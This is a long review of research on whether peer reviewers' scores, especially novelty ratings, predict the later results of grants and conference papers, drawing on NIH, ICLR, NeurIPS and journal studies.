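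A test with an LLM supports the idea that the scores reflect general quality. Liu and Zhai used an LLM system to rate each paper from its title, its abstract and a summary of related work. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' technical novelty scores. When they replaced each summary with one from another paper chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68. The LLM therefore predicted the novelty scores almost as well without the right summary, although it may have known some of the related work from its training.

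The correlation disappeared when Liu and Zhai looked only at accepted papers, which they take as further evidence that the system was picking up quality. This evidence is less convincing because 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the high-novelty group, so their novelty scores hardly differed. That range restriction alone could have removed most of the correlation.

Reviews of proposals show a similar overlap before there are any results to judge. Among Si and colleagues' reviewers, novelty scores correlated strongly with overall scores (0.73) and excitement (0.72), less with expected effectiveness (0.36), and hardly at all with feasibility (−0.07). Reviewers seem to find new ideas exciting, or to see exciting ideas as new. They probably weren't just giving ideas they liked high marks on everything, since feasibility scores should then have risen too.

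This overlap could make novelty scores correlate with results even if novelty itself doesn't help. Suppose overall scores have a correlation of 0.4 with results, and novelty scores are related to results only through overall scores. With a correlation of 0.73 between the two scores, novelty scores would still have a correlation of about 0.29 with results. Comparing only ideas with the same overall score would remove this false signal, but it could also hide a real benefit of novelty if reviewers had already counted novelty in the overall score.

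### What a high score can mean

Reviewers may give an idea a high novelty score because it differs from existing work, but also because they didn't know about a close predecessor, found the description persuasive or liked the idea in general. An unrecognized copy of a successful method could do very well when executed, since the method has already worked once. A follow-up study would then count an old idea as a successful novel one. General approval could also predict success, but because reviewers had noticed strengths other than novelty. A persuasive description alone gives no particular reason to expect good results.

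A funder could check some of these explanations before paying for the work. It could ask a second specialist to spend an hour looking for the closest earlier paper, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did, and have someone rewrite the proposals in a common style before review. A reviewer's general approval of a proposal is harder to separate from the novelty score, because the same person usually scores every criterion. Having one group score only novelty and another score the other criteria would at least stop one reviewer's enthusiasm from raising every score.

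## Grant panel scores and what funded projects later produced

Much of the evidence on whether early ratings predict results comes from studies of research grants, especially NIH grants. NIH panels give each proposal an overall merit score, so these studies can't show whether the more novel proposals did better.

### How a panel arrives at a percentile

Most of the studies cover R01 grants, the NIH's standard award for a single project lasting up to five years. Three reviewers read each application in depth and give it preliminary scores, and the panel usually discusses only the better-scoring half. All eligible panel members then score those applications, and the NIH converts each average into a percentile. An application at the 10th percentile is among the best 10% that the panel reviewed, so lower numbers are better. Ranking applications within each panel stops them from getting more funding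 just because their panel scored leniently.

The NIH's institutes make the final decisions, mostly by funding applications in order of score. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications for new R01s from 2007 and 2008. The institutes funded about 95% of applications in the top ten percentiles, 57% of those between the 15th and 20th, and 3% of those between the 35th and 40th. About 15% of awards went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone.

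### The first NIH studies

Jeremy Berg, then at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the NIH, compared the percentiles of 789 R01 grants from 2006 with their output. He reported the results in two blog posts, the second of which was NIGMS's *Productivity Metrics and Peer Review Scores, Continued* (2011). Better-scored grants tended to have more citations, a pattern 3.5 standard deviations stronger than a random ordering would produce. But grants with similar percentiles had very different results. The middle half of all the grants had between 26 and 156 citations.

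Berg then separated the 357 new grants from the 432 renewals, which extend a project the NIH has already funded. Among renewals, output fell fairly steadily as percentiles got worse. Among new grants, it hardly changed, dipping slightly until about the 12th percentile and then rising again. This difference matters for judging ideas because reviewers of a renewal can see what the project has produced so far, while reviewers of a new grant have to predict more of the outcome from the proposal.

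In a column for a biochemists' society magazine, ASBMB Today (2013), Berg reported a correlation of −0.09 between percentile and citations for about 400 of the renewals, where a negative number means that better-scored grants were cited more. With so few grants, the 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.01. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, cite the column as finding no correlation, but Berg described a modest decline, with grants between the 15th and 20th percentiles producing about 20% less than the best-scored ones.

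The same column shows how averaging can make a weak relationship look strong. When Berg averaged the output of every ten grants with neighboring percentiles, the correlation strengthened to −0.30. With averages of 100 grants, it was −0.91. Averaging cancels most of the differences between individual grants and leaves the trend. The trend is therefore real, but a percentile reveals little about any one grant, since the correlation across individual grants was only −0.09.

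The other early study is stronger evidence against the scores. Danthi and colleagues (2014) followed 1,492 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. According to Fang and colleagues, Danthi's team found no correlation between percentile and either publications or citations, even after adjusting for many other variables. If the true correlation had been −0.09, a study of that size would have had about a 93% chance of detecting it. Either the panels in that field predicted output less well, or the study missed a real correlation by chance.

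### A sample of 137,215 grants

In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) had far more data, covering 137,215 R01 grants from 1980 to 2008. For each grant, they counted publications that acknowledged it within five years, citations to those publications up to 2013, and patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its publications. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints the paper with annotations.

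Li and Agha wanted to know whether panels learn anything from a proposal that they couldn't learn from the applicant's CV. A panel could look good at predicting results just by favoring scientists with strong records. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, then adjusted for progressively more facts about the applicant. The table shows the drop in output associated with a percentile score that was one standard deviation (about ten points) worse.

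| What the comparison holds constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Panel, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

The applicant's publication record accounts for roughly a quarter of the relationship between panel scores and citations. Once Li and Agha adjusted for it, adjusting for other facts about the applicant made almost no difference to that relationship. This is fairly good evidence that panels get some information from the proposals themselves. It isn't conclusive, because reviewers know things about applicants that no database records, such as who has a talented new postdoc. The adjustments also leave out the size of the grant.

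A score one SD worse went with 14% fewer patents, 16% fewer papers in the most-cited 5% of their year, and 22% fewer in the most-cited 0.1%. Li and Agha take the stronger relationship among the most successful papers as evidence against the common complaint that panels reject risky projects that could be very influential. Their data can't settle that complaint, because a panel might reject most such projects and still accurately rank the ones it funds. Their interpretation also fits poorly with Berg's smaller sample, in which highly cited papers were spread fairly evenly across the score percentiles.

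Panels did not appear to screen out unsuccessful work. Among funded grants, a project's percentile score had no visible relationship with how many of its papers were in the least-cited 20%, after adjusting for the applicant's record. This may reflect the measure more than the panels' judgment, because a productive project can publish minor papers alongside important ones.

### The same data up to the 20th percentile

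Some of the grants in that sample had percentiles worse than 40 and would have had little chance of funding by the 2010s. Fang and colleagues reanalyzed only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, the range where the NIH now makes most of its difficult choices. They did not adjust for applicant, field or year.

Within this group, percentile explained less than 1% of the variation in citations. Fang and colleagues also divided the grants into those above and below the median number of citations. If one grant is picked at random from each half, the more cited grant has the better percentile about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two halves had average percentiles of 9.2 and 9.9. Of the grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

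The two papers describe a relationship of about the same strength but reach different conclusions about whether one this weak is useful. Explaining 0.78% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, the same as Berg's (ignoring the sign). In Li and Agha, a score one SD worse went with a 14.8% drop in citations, or about 43 for an average grant, which had 291. Citations had an SD of 574, so the drop was roughly 0.08 SD.

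Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and let the NIH choose among those at random or according to its priorities. Their figures allow a rough estimate of what a lottery would lose. Grants received 9.6 fewer citations for each percentile point by which their scores worsened. If the NIH could afford only half of the top 20%, choosing the better-scored half instead of a random half would improve the average percentile by nearly five points. That corresponds to about 46 more citations per grant, or around 15% of the average. Part of this gain would come from the applicants' records, which a funder could look up without a panel, and the NIH would give up the rest to save reviewers' time.

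Fang and colleagues say that scores can't separate applications between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. Their main evidence is a comparison of average output at each percentile. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than every lower-ranked group, but from the 3rd percentile on, no group differed significantly from its neighbors.

That test would miss a steady decline. Each percentile has about 4,900 grants, and citations vary so much that two neighboring percentiles would have to differ by about 24 citations for the difference to be significant. A decline of 9.6 citations per point would be too small to detect between neighbors, but it would add up to about 163 citations between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. The lack of a significant difference between neighbors therefore doesn't mean that grants at the 4th and 19th percentiles are cited equally often. The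 decline may well be steeper at the very top and flatter below, as Li and Agha's curves suggest.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, an overview of funding methods, repeats the claim that there is essentially no signal in the range from 2% to 20%, and cites the 54% figure. That figure comes from all 102,740 grants, including the top 2%, so it doesn't show where in the range the scores stop being useful. Grants with 130 and 5,000 citations also count as equal successes in that figure, because both are above the median. If panels are better at spotting rare big successes than at sorting ordinary projects, as Li and Agha found, dividing grants at the median would hide much of what panels can do.

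### Why the correlations are hard to trust

Lindner and Nakamura, who both worked at the NIH center that manages most of these panels, argued in 2015 that no study of this kind can test whether peer review works. Their first objection is that funded applications cover a narrow range of scores, since 97% of those they examined were at the 30th percentile or better.

If the quality that reviewers perceive follows a bell curve, the usual correction raises a correlation of 0.09 in the top fifth to about 0.19 among all applicants. Assuming instead that citations fall in a straight line with percentile gives about 0.4, but that assumption can't hold across all applicants, because a loss of 9.6 citations per point would bring the average grant to zero citations by about the 45th percentile. A figure near 0.19 is more plausible, but it is still a guess about thousands of projects that were never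 carried out.

Their second objection is that the few funded projects with poor scores aren't typical of poorly scored applications, because the institutes hand-pick them. Li and Agha's data support this. About 1% of their grants had percentiles worse than 50, and within this small group, worse scores went with more citations. Program staff seem to have picked promising projects. Fang and colleagues' sample is less affected, because institutes fund most applications with percentiles better than 20.

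The third objection is that the project the NIH funds often differs from the one the panel scored. After the review, staff negotiate with applicants, who may fix a weak design or drop an unnecessary experiment, but the score stays the same. Poorly scored proposals have more to fix, so these revisions should also weaken the correlation.

Other differences between projects could strengthen the relationship between scores and citations. In Lindner and Nakamura's data, projects with worse scores had larger budget cuts, lost more of their planned time and waited longer for their money. Fang and colleagues add that the NIH became more selective over the same decades that papers began to attract more citations, so recent grants have both better percentiles and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this last problem by comparing grants within the same panel and year, and still found that better scores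 went with more citations. Nobody has measured whether the remaining biases cancel out.

Lindner and Nakamura also object to citations as a measure of success. Scientists cite studies with large, clear effects more often than equally relevant studies with small or uncertain ones, and some papers with over 1,000 citations have failed to hold up. A panel that favored careful projects over exciting ones could therefore improve science even if its scores correlated poorly with citations. The objection applies equally to studies that favor peer review, so neither Li and Agha's result nor the earlier, less favorable ones establish whether the panels chose well.

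### A program outside the NIH

Gallo and colleagues studied a biomedical program that differed from the NIH in several useful ways. The American Institute of Biological Sciences ran its reviews from 1999 to 2006, mostly with panels of about ten people. It recruited mostly new reviewers each year to suit the applications. Applicants couldn't revise and resubmit a rejected proposal, so no score reflected a second attempt. The program funded 227 applications, about 11% of those it received.

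Grants with better scores had more citations, after adjusting for the age of each paper. Gallo and colleagues call the correlation moderate and report that scores explained 44% of the variation. Like Berg's −0.91, this figure comes from averages. They grouped grants with identical scores and fitted a line through the 21 group averages, some of which represented a single grant. They also compared individual grants with scores above and below the median, and that result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, or 3% of the variation. This is higher than the NIH figures, but with 227 grants the difference could easily be due to chance.

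*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* analyzed the same grants individually and confirmed the relationship. The best-scored grants had about twice the average number of citations for their field and year. A third of all the grants had no citations.

In the same study, grants whose reviewers had disagreed more did no better on average and showed no sign of more extreme results. This was a test of the popular idea that a proposal that divides its reviewers may be worth the risk. However, the study lacked the proposals most relevant to that idea, because a proposal that one reviewer loved and the others didn't usually had too poor an average score to be funded.

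### Separating weak proposals from strong ones

Many researchers have concluded that panels can tell good proposals from bad ones but can't rank the good ones. Fang and colleagues write that there is general agreement on the first point. Panels probably can tell good proposals from bad ones, but studies of funded grants can't confirm it because they include so few proposals that reviewers considered bad.

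One reason to believe it is that any score with some random error will separate proposals that are far apart in quality more reliably than proposals that are close together. In his column, Berg estimated the size of this error by simulation. He ranked the renewals by their actual output, added random errors to the ranks and checked whether the results were as scattered as the real scores. Scoring errors alone couldn't produce enough scatter. He got a match by assuming a scoring error of about ten percentile points and also that half of the grants were more productive for reasons the reviewers weren't judging.

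With a ten-point error, a proposal that truly belongs at the 15th percentile would beat one that belongs at the 5th about a quarter of the time, while one that belongs at the 55th almost never would. If the NIH funded everything that scored at the 12th percentile or better, 29% of the proposals that belonged in that group would miss out. Letting them apply a second time would reduce this to 8%. The ten-point estimate depends on Berg's assumption about the other causes of scatter, and he thought that scores for new applications were considerably less certain.

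Agreement between reviewers seems to show the same pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* counted an application as fundable if it scored better than 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81% to 82% of cases for the poorer applications, but in only 33% to 35% for the best ones. Much of this gap comes from the position of the cutoff. Two reviewers who give an application a 3 and a 4.5 count as agreeing that it is unfundable, while two who give it a 1.8 and a 2.1 count as disagreeing. The reviewers' scores were further apart for the poorer applications.

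The mix of applications also affects estimates of reliability. Researchers often measure reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes a review of seven studies with ICCs between 0 and 0.50. Several of the studies included only strong applications, such as the top 18%, and ICCs were higher when the data covered the full range.

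Reviewers can also agree closely without being able to rank the proposals. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts who assessed proposals for an EU program of research fellowships and training, and suggests that this was partly because the proposals were so good. If almost every proposal deserves a high score, reviewers will give similar scores even if they have different favorites.

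*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers the whole range of applications to four Norwegian funders, with 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications. Average reviewer reliability (ICC) ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, depending on the funder. Applications had nearly five reviewers on average. If the ICCs describe the reliability of those reviewers' combined score, a single reviewer's reliability would be about 0.18 to 0.28, close to the 0.17 to 0.37 that earlier studies found at American, Austrian and Norwegian funders. Across that earlier range, a funder would need between six and 15 reviewers per application for the combined score to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

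Reviewers' stable tendencies to score harshly or leniently accounted for only 3% of the disagreement. Differences between applications, some of which are harder to agree on, accounted for 24%, and most of the rest had no identifiable source. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to bring only small improvements.

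A direct test would have to follow rejected proposals. Bornmann and colleagues (2008) followed successful and unsuccessful fellowship applicants, but such a study mostly tests whether a panel can pick productive scientists. A rejected applicant may do excellent work on some other idea, and that work would not show whether the panel was right to reject the original proposal.

The case for panels is therefore strongest when a funder can support a large share of applicants and mainly needs to avoid the weak ones, and it weakens as that share shrinks. With Berg's ten-point error, a funder that supports one proposal in 20, like the ERC, would reject about half of the proposals that truly belong in the top 5%.

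## Conference review scores and later citations

Studies of grants have no results for most rejected proposals. Machine-learning conferences make rejected work easier to track, because the paper already exists and its authors can post it online or publish it elsewhere. ICLR also makes its reviews and scores public on OpenReview, including those of rejected papers, so anyone can compare them with later citations.

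Conference scores are an imperfect test of ideas because reviewers score finished papers. They can see whether a method worked, so their scores reflect the execution as well as the idea. Reviewers who had only a proposal would probably predict citations less well. Projects that failed completely are also mostly missing from the data, because their authors had little to submit.

### NeurIPS 2014

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked up the citations of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014, when they chaired its program. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores (overall ratings from 1 to 10) and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Using the logarithm keeps a few very highly cited papers from dominating the result.

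Reviewers also gave each paper an impact score, which is the closest thing to a novelty rating in any of these studies. A score of 2 meant the work was "different enough from typical submissions" to have a major impact on some researchers, and a 1 meant it was incremental and unlikely to have much impact, even if well executed. The score correlated with log citations at 0.16 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.25).

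The impact score combines a forecast with a judgment of how different the paper is, so the result isn't evidence about novelty alone. The comparison with quality scores is also uneven because NeurIPS chose papers mainly on quality. Quality scores therefore varied less among the accepted papers, which limited how well they could predict citations. Impact scores, however, were less reliable. When two committees independently reviewed 166 papers, their impact scores correlated 0.27, compared with 0.55 for quality. Without the random error in impact scores, their correlation with citations would be about 0.31.

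The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations. Popular topics could have the same effect, because more reviewers know them well and more researchers can cite the papers.

Cortes and Lawrence could trace 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among these the quality score had a correlation of 0.22 with log citations, compared with 0.05 among accepted papers. They conclude that reviewers are better at recognizing weak papers than strong ones. The wider range of scores among rejected papers explains part of the difference. If NeurIPS had accepted papers strictly by score, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among accepted ones, just outside the 95% interval around the observed 0.05. Some rejected papers were still very influential,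 and the most cited one has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

### How acceptance raises the correlation

*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) reports a much higher figure. It ranks all submissions to ICLR 2020 by average review score and by citations per day since the paper first appeared online, and finds a correlation of 0.46 between the two rankings.

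Part of this correlation comes from acceptance itself, since ICLR presents most of the high-scoring papers to thousands of researchers, who may then cite them. When Tran and colleagues looked at each group separately, the correlation fell to 0.22 among rejected and withdrawn papers and 0.17 among those accepted as posters. It was about zero among papers chosen for short talks (spotlights) or full talks (orals).

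Tran and colleagues attribute most of the 0.46 correlation to exposure at the conference. But separating the groups also narrows the range of scores, which by itself would reduce the correlation to about 0.35 among rejected papers. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.22, so acceptance seems to matter, though less than the drop from 0.46 suggests. The results for talks are imprecise because there were only 107 spotlights and 48 orals, and the 95% interval for orals runs from −0.29 to 0.28.

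Accepted papers may get more citations partly because area chairs, who make the decisions at ICLR, can notice strengths that the scores miss. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) notes that separating this effect from that of exposure would require a conference to accept some papers at random.

The scores may also partly result from the decision. Reviewers can change them after reading the authors' reply and discussing the paper. At ICLR 2025, this process raised the correlation between two reviews of the same paper from 0.15 to 0.33, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026). Almost all of the increase came from changes to the scores of papers that ICLR later accepted. The records don't show whether reviewers changed their scores before or after the decision took shape.

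Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoided the effect of acceptance on citations by studying only rejected papers, 10,625 of them from ICLR 2017 to 2024. Wang selected the highest-scoring rejected papers from each year, up to 10% of the number accepted. Their citations over two years averaged 6.6 percentile points higher than those of randomly chosen rejected papers, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. With a limit of 1% instead of 10%, the advantage was 10.7 points. Wang could not find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers, but the advantage at the 10% limit stayed between 5 and 10 points under three different assumptions about them.

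Wang also tested whether a conference could find overlooked work by trusting one enthusiastic reviewer. On average, rejected papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did were cited about as often as randomly chosen ones, but this doesn't rule out a few great successes among them.

*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) has the largest sample, with 15,002 accepted papers from OpenReview. The correlation between average score and log citations per month was 0.19 overall, 0.15 for ICLR and between 0.09 and 0.10 for each year of NeurIPS. The overall figure may be higher because it also compares papers from different venues. Hoepner and colleagues left out papers with no citations, which removes the least successful ones.

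These correlations are easier to compare after correcting them for range restriction. The table assumes that each conference accepted exactly the top-scoring quarter of its submissions. ICLR's actual acceptance rate is closer to 30%, but using that rate would make little difference.

| Papers | Observed correlation | Estimate for all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 0.05 | 0.10 |
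| NeurIPS 2014, rejected | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| ICLR 2020, rejected or withdrawn | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| ICLR 2018–2023, accepted | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023, accepted | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.17 to 0.21 |

The ICLR estimates are somewhat higher than the roughly 0.19 for NIH applications, as expected when reviewers can see the results. They may be too high for more recent conferences. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' initial opinions of the same paper fell from 0.27 at ICLR 2023 to 0.19 at ICLR 2027, while the number of reviews per paper fell from about four to three. Together, these changes would reduce a correlation of 0.29 between initial scores and citations to about 0.24.

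### Papers that change a field's direction

Citation counts don't distinguish a paper that redirects a field from one that makes a useful refinement. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) therefore measured the disruptiveness of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. A program follows random chains of citations and learns two vectors (lists of numbers) for each paper. One represents the earlier work the paper builds on, and the other the later work that builds on the paper.

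disruptiveness = 1 − cosine similarity of the two vectors

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a paper's disruptiveness is higher when the work that followed it is less similar to the work that came before it.

Reviewers' average scores were unrelated to this measure of disruption, with a correlation of −0.003 among 8,586 accepted papers. Accepted papers (average 0.760) were no more disruptive than rejected ones (0.762). The sample was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.03, so a useful relationship would probably have shown up.

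However, the measure uses only citations between ICLR papers and could score just 62% of the submissions. It also ranks some influential papers low. One of the conference's best-paper winners, on image-generating diffusion models, is at the 26th percentile because later work stayed close to what had come before. A paper can also be disruptive even if its method doesn't work especially well.

Huang also argues that reviewers undervalue papers that connect separate topics, because these papers ranked about 15 percentile points higher on disruptiveness than on review scores. But work that builds on such a paper is likely to spread into other topics, which would raise the paper's disruptiveness even if reviewers had judged it fairly.

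### The novelty scores nobody has followed up

All of these ICLR studies used overall scores. No published study appears to have compared the separate novelty scores from ICLR 2022 and 2023 with citations, although both are public. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) finds that papers citing more recent work scored higher for empirical novelty. Hoepner and colleagues included the 2023 novelty scores in their dataset but compared only the overall scores with citations.

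The most useful analysis would take rejected papers with the same overall score and check whether those with higher novelty scores later received more citations. If so, the novelty score would provide information that isn't in the overall score. If not, novelty might still matter, since the overall score may already include it.

Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because reviewers rated novelty and significance together, and Liu and Zhai found that clearly high or low scores nearly match acceptance decisions. It also wouldn't show that novelty ratings of proposals predict anything, because these reviewers had already seen the papers' results.

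### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know more about their papers than reviewers do, including which experiments failed. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey conducted just after the submission deadline for the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The survey asked authors with several submissions to rank them by quality, and the researchers then counted citations over 16 months. The table shows the average citations of each author's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked papers.

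| Papers compared | By author's ranking | By reviewers' first scores | By reviewers' final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, highest vs lowest | 27.4 vs 13.8 | 23.6 vs 18.2 | 25.6 vs 17.6 |
| Rejected, highest vs lowest | 12.4 vs 6.4 | 10.0 vs 8.7 | 10.0 vs 9.2 |

Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers. For accepted papers, this conclusion depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first among their submissions, but reviewers gave it a lower final score than the others. Without it, the citation gap between higher- and lower-rated papers would be roughly 10 using authors' rankings and 11 using reviewers' final scores, so neither would be clearly better. The evidence from rejected papers is stronger because no single paper could account for the difference.

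Authors can also help their favorites succeed, such as by giving more talks about them or building on them in later work. The result held when Su and colleagues excluded self-citations, and authors had posted their highest- and lowest-ranked papers online at about the same time. These checks don't cover every kind of promotion.

A conference or funder also has to compare the work of different people, which these rankings can't do. Authors in the experiment had little reason to be dishonest, since ICML didn't use the rankings in its decisions, though it planned to start in 2026. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) warns that authors could learn over several conferences to rank their papers strategically, and that the system may favor researchers who submit a lot.

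### Field size, fame and delay

Citations depend partly on how many people work on a topic. When Hoepner and colleagues split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation with review scores became stronger in some fields and disappeared in others. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that ICLR papers with the same score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Comparing each paper only with others from the same field and year would help, but it would be difficult for the most novel papers, because a new topic may have few researchers to cite them and no established field to compare them with.

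Famous authors and institutions attract citations regardless of a paper's quality, and they may also get more papers accepted. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) found that among ICLR papers with the same scores near the cutoff, those without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint had revealed who the authors were and 0.2 points otherwise. Fame can therefore make acceptance look like a better predictor of citations than it is. Ibrahim and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for citations to the authors' earlier work.

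Early citations are also a poor guide to a paper's eventual influence, particularly if the paper is novel. Ibrahim and colleagues note that novel work tends to be undervalued at first. Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years to count citations, but Su and colleagues waited only 16 months, and Tran and colleagues published their analysis in the same year as the conference they studied. If novel papers take longer to gain citations, a study with such a short follow-up could find no link between novelty scores and citations even if the scores predict influence ten years later.

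## Whether reviewers back novel proposals and whether novel work pays off

Many scientists believe that reviewers mark down unusual proposals. If they do, funders may be missing good projects, or reviewers may be right that unusual projects tend to fail. Telling which is true requires evidence on both how novelty affects reviewers' verdicts and how novel work turns out. Most available studies compute novelty from a document's keywords or references, so they provide only indirect evidence about reviewers' novelty ratings.

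### Scores for novel proposals

The best-known experiment was part of an American medical school's real grant competition for research on hormone-related disease. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which were about six pages long. The reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

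A librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. Boudreau and colleagues then measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million biomedical articles.

Overall, the more novel proposals scored lower. After adjustments for topic, the author's record and features of the text such as the number of references, the most novel proposal's expected score was 2.67 points, or about one standard deviation, below the least novel one's. But scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty.

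This result depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the gap was 0.25 points and could easily be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues found that adding more adjustments generally made the penalty larger, so they argue that hidden differences between proposals are unlikely to explain it. But the adjusted figure comes from only 689 of the 2,130 reviews, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 reviews each, because the necessary information was available only for authors at the host university. A proposal is equally novel whoever reads it, so the sample for studying novelty is closer to 50 than to 689. Adjusting so few proposals for many keywords leaves little variation in novelty to analyze.

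Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers could randomize who read a proposal but not how novel it was. It does support their other main finding, that reviewers with the closest expertise scored proposals about a point lower than reviewers with the most distant expertise did. Nobody compared the scores with later results, so the low scores for novel proposals may have been accurate.

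Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018) reviewed the wider literature in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* and concluded that peer review is "probably anti-innovation". The "probably" seems appropriate, because the estimate from Boudreau and colleagues changes a lot with the adjustments.

### When reviewers see each other's scores

Reviewers on a panel usually share opinions before they settle on a score, and this could hurt novel proposals if criticism carries more weight than praise. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two medical research competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After reviewers scored a proposal, the researchers showed them a made-up range of scores, said it came from other reviewers, and let them change their own scores. The range came without written criticism.

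Reviewers who saw lower scores than their own cut their score by 0.76 points more than reviewers who saw similar scores. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45 points. Part of this gap comes from the design, since reviewers who gave very high scores could only see lower ones and had more room to move down. Among reviewers with middling scores, who could have seen either, the decrease was 0.63 points and the increase was 0.56. Adjusting for the exact original score gives 0.66 and 0.50. Lower scores may still influence reviewers more than higher ones, but the difference is smaller than the gap between 0.76 and 0.45.

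In the second competition, reviewers also explained their decisions. Those who saw lower scores often went back to the proposal to look for weaknesses they had missed, while those who saw similar or higher scores were more likely to write that they trusted their own judgment. Lane and colleagues looked at 160 reviews in which the invented range happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. Reviewers lowered 25% of these scores and raised 9%, and the changes pushed 40% of the would-be winners in each competition out of the winning group.

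The study didn't measure how novel or risky the proposals were. Its link to novelty rests on the inference that unusual proposals have more visible weaknesses and so lose more when reviewers look for them. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, provide some support for this. They gave reviewers mock comments on proposals and found that the risks in the comments predicted scores more strongly than the strengths did. But a proposal can be risky without being novel, for example if it needs more patients than a hospital can recruit.

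### Why journals might favor novelty

Journals seem to favor novel work. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physical-science journals. They rated a manuscript as more novel if its reference list contained more unusual combinations of journals. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth.

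Editors were responsible for most of this preference. They were 5.6 percentage points more likely to send the most novel fifth of papers out for review than the least novel fifth. Reviewers' recommendations had little to do with novelty overall, though reviewers at the physical-science journals slightly favored it. Among papers with equally favorable reviews, editors were 7.0 points more likely to accept the most novel fifth than the least novel, and 18.1 points more likely at *Cell*. The acceptance rate was also 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth of papers, whose typical reference pairs were the most common, than for the least conventional fifth. A paper can be both novel and conventional if it adds a few unusual combinations to a mostly familiar reference list.

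Missing data make these figures less certain. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly calculated novelty from published versions, so they left out rejected manuscripts they couldn't trace, including about half of those *Cell* rejected. If the missing manuscripts were unusually novel, the study overstates how well novel work does.

Journals could favor novelty while funders disfavor it, without either being biased. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which reviewers value ideas that would change their minds. Such ideas must seem unlikely at first, and a proposal, unlike a paper, has no results to persuade reviewers otherwise.

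Suppose a reviewer gives a surprising hypothesis a 10% chance of being true and a familiar one 60%, and considers the surprising one worth three times as much if it is true. As proposals, they have expected values of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the reviewer prefers the familiar one. Now suppose an experiment on each hypothesis gives a positive result that is 50 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds of each hypothesis go up 50-fold, which raises the probabilities to 85% and 99%. The expected values are now about 2.5 and 1.0, so the same reviewer prefers the surprising paper.

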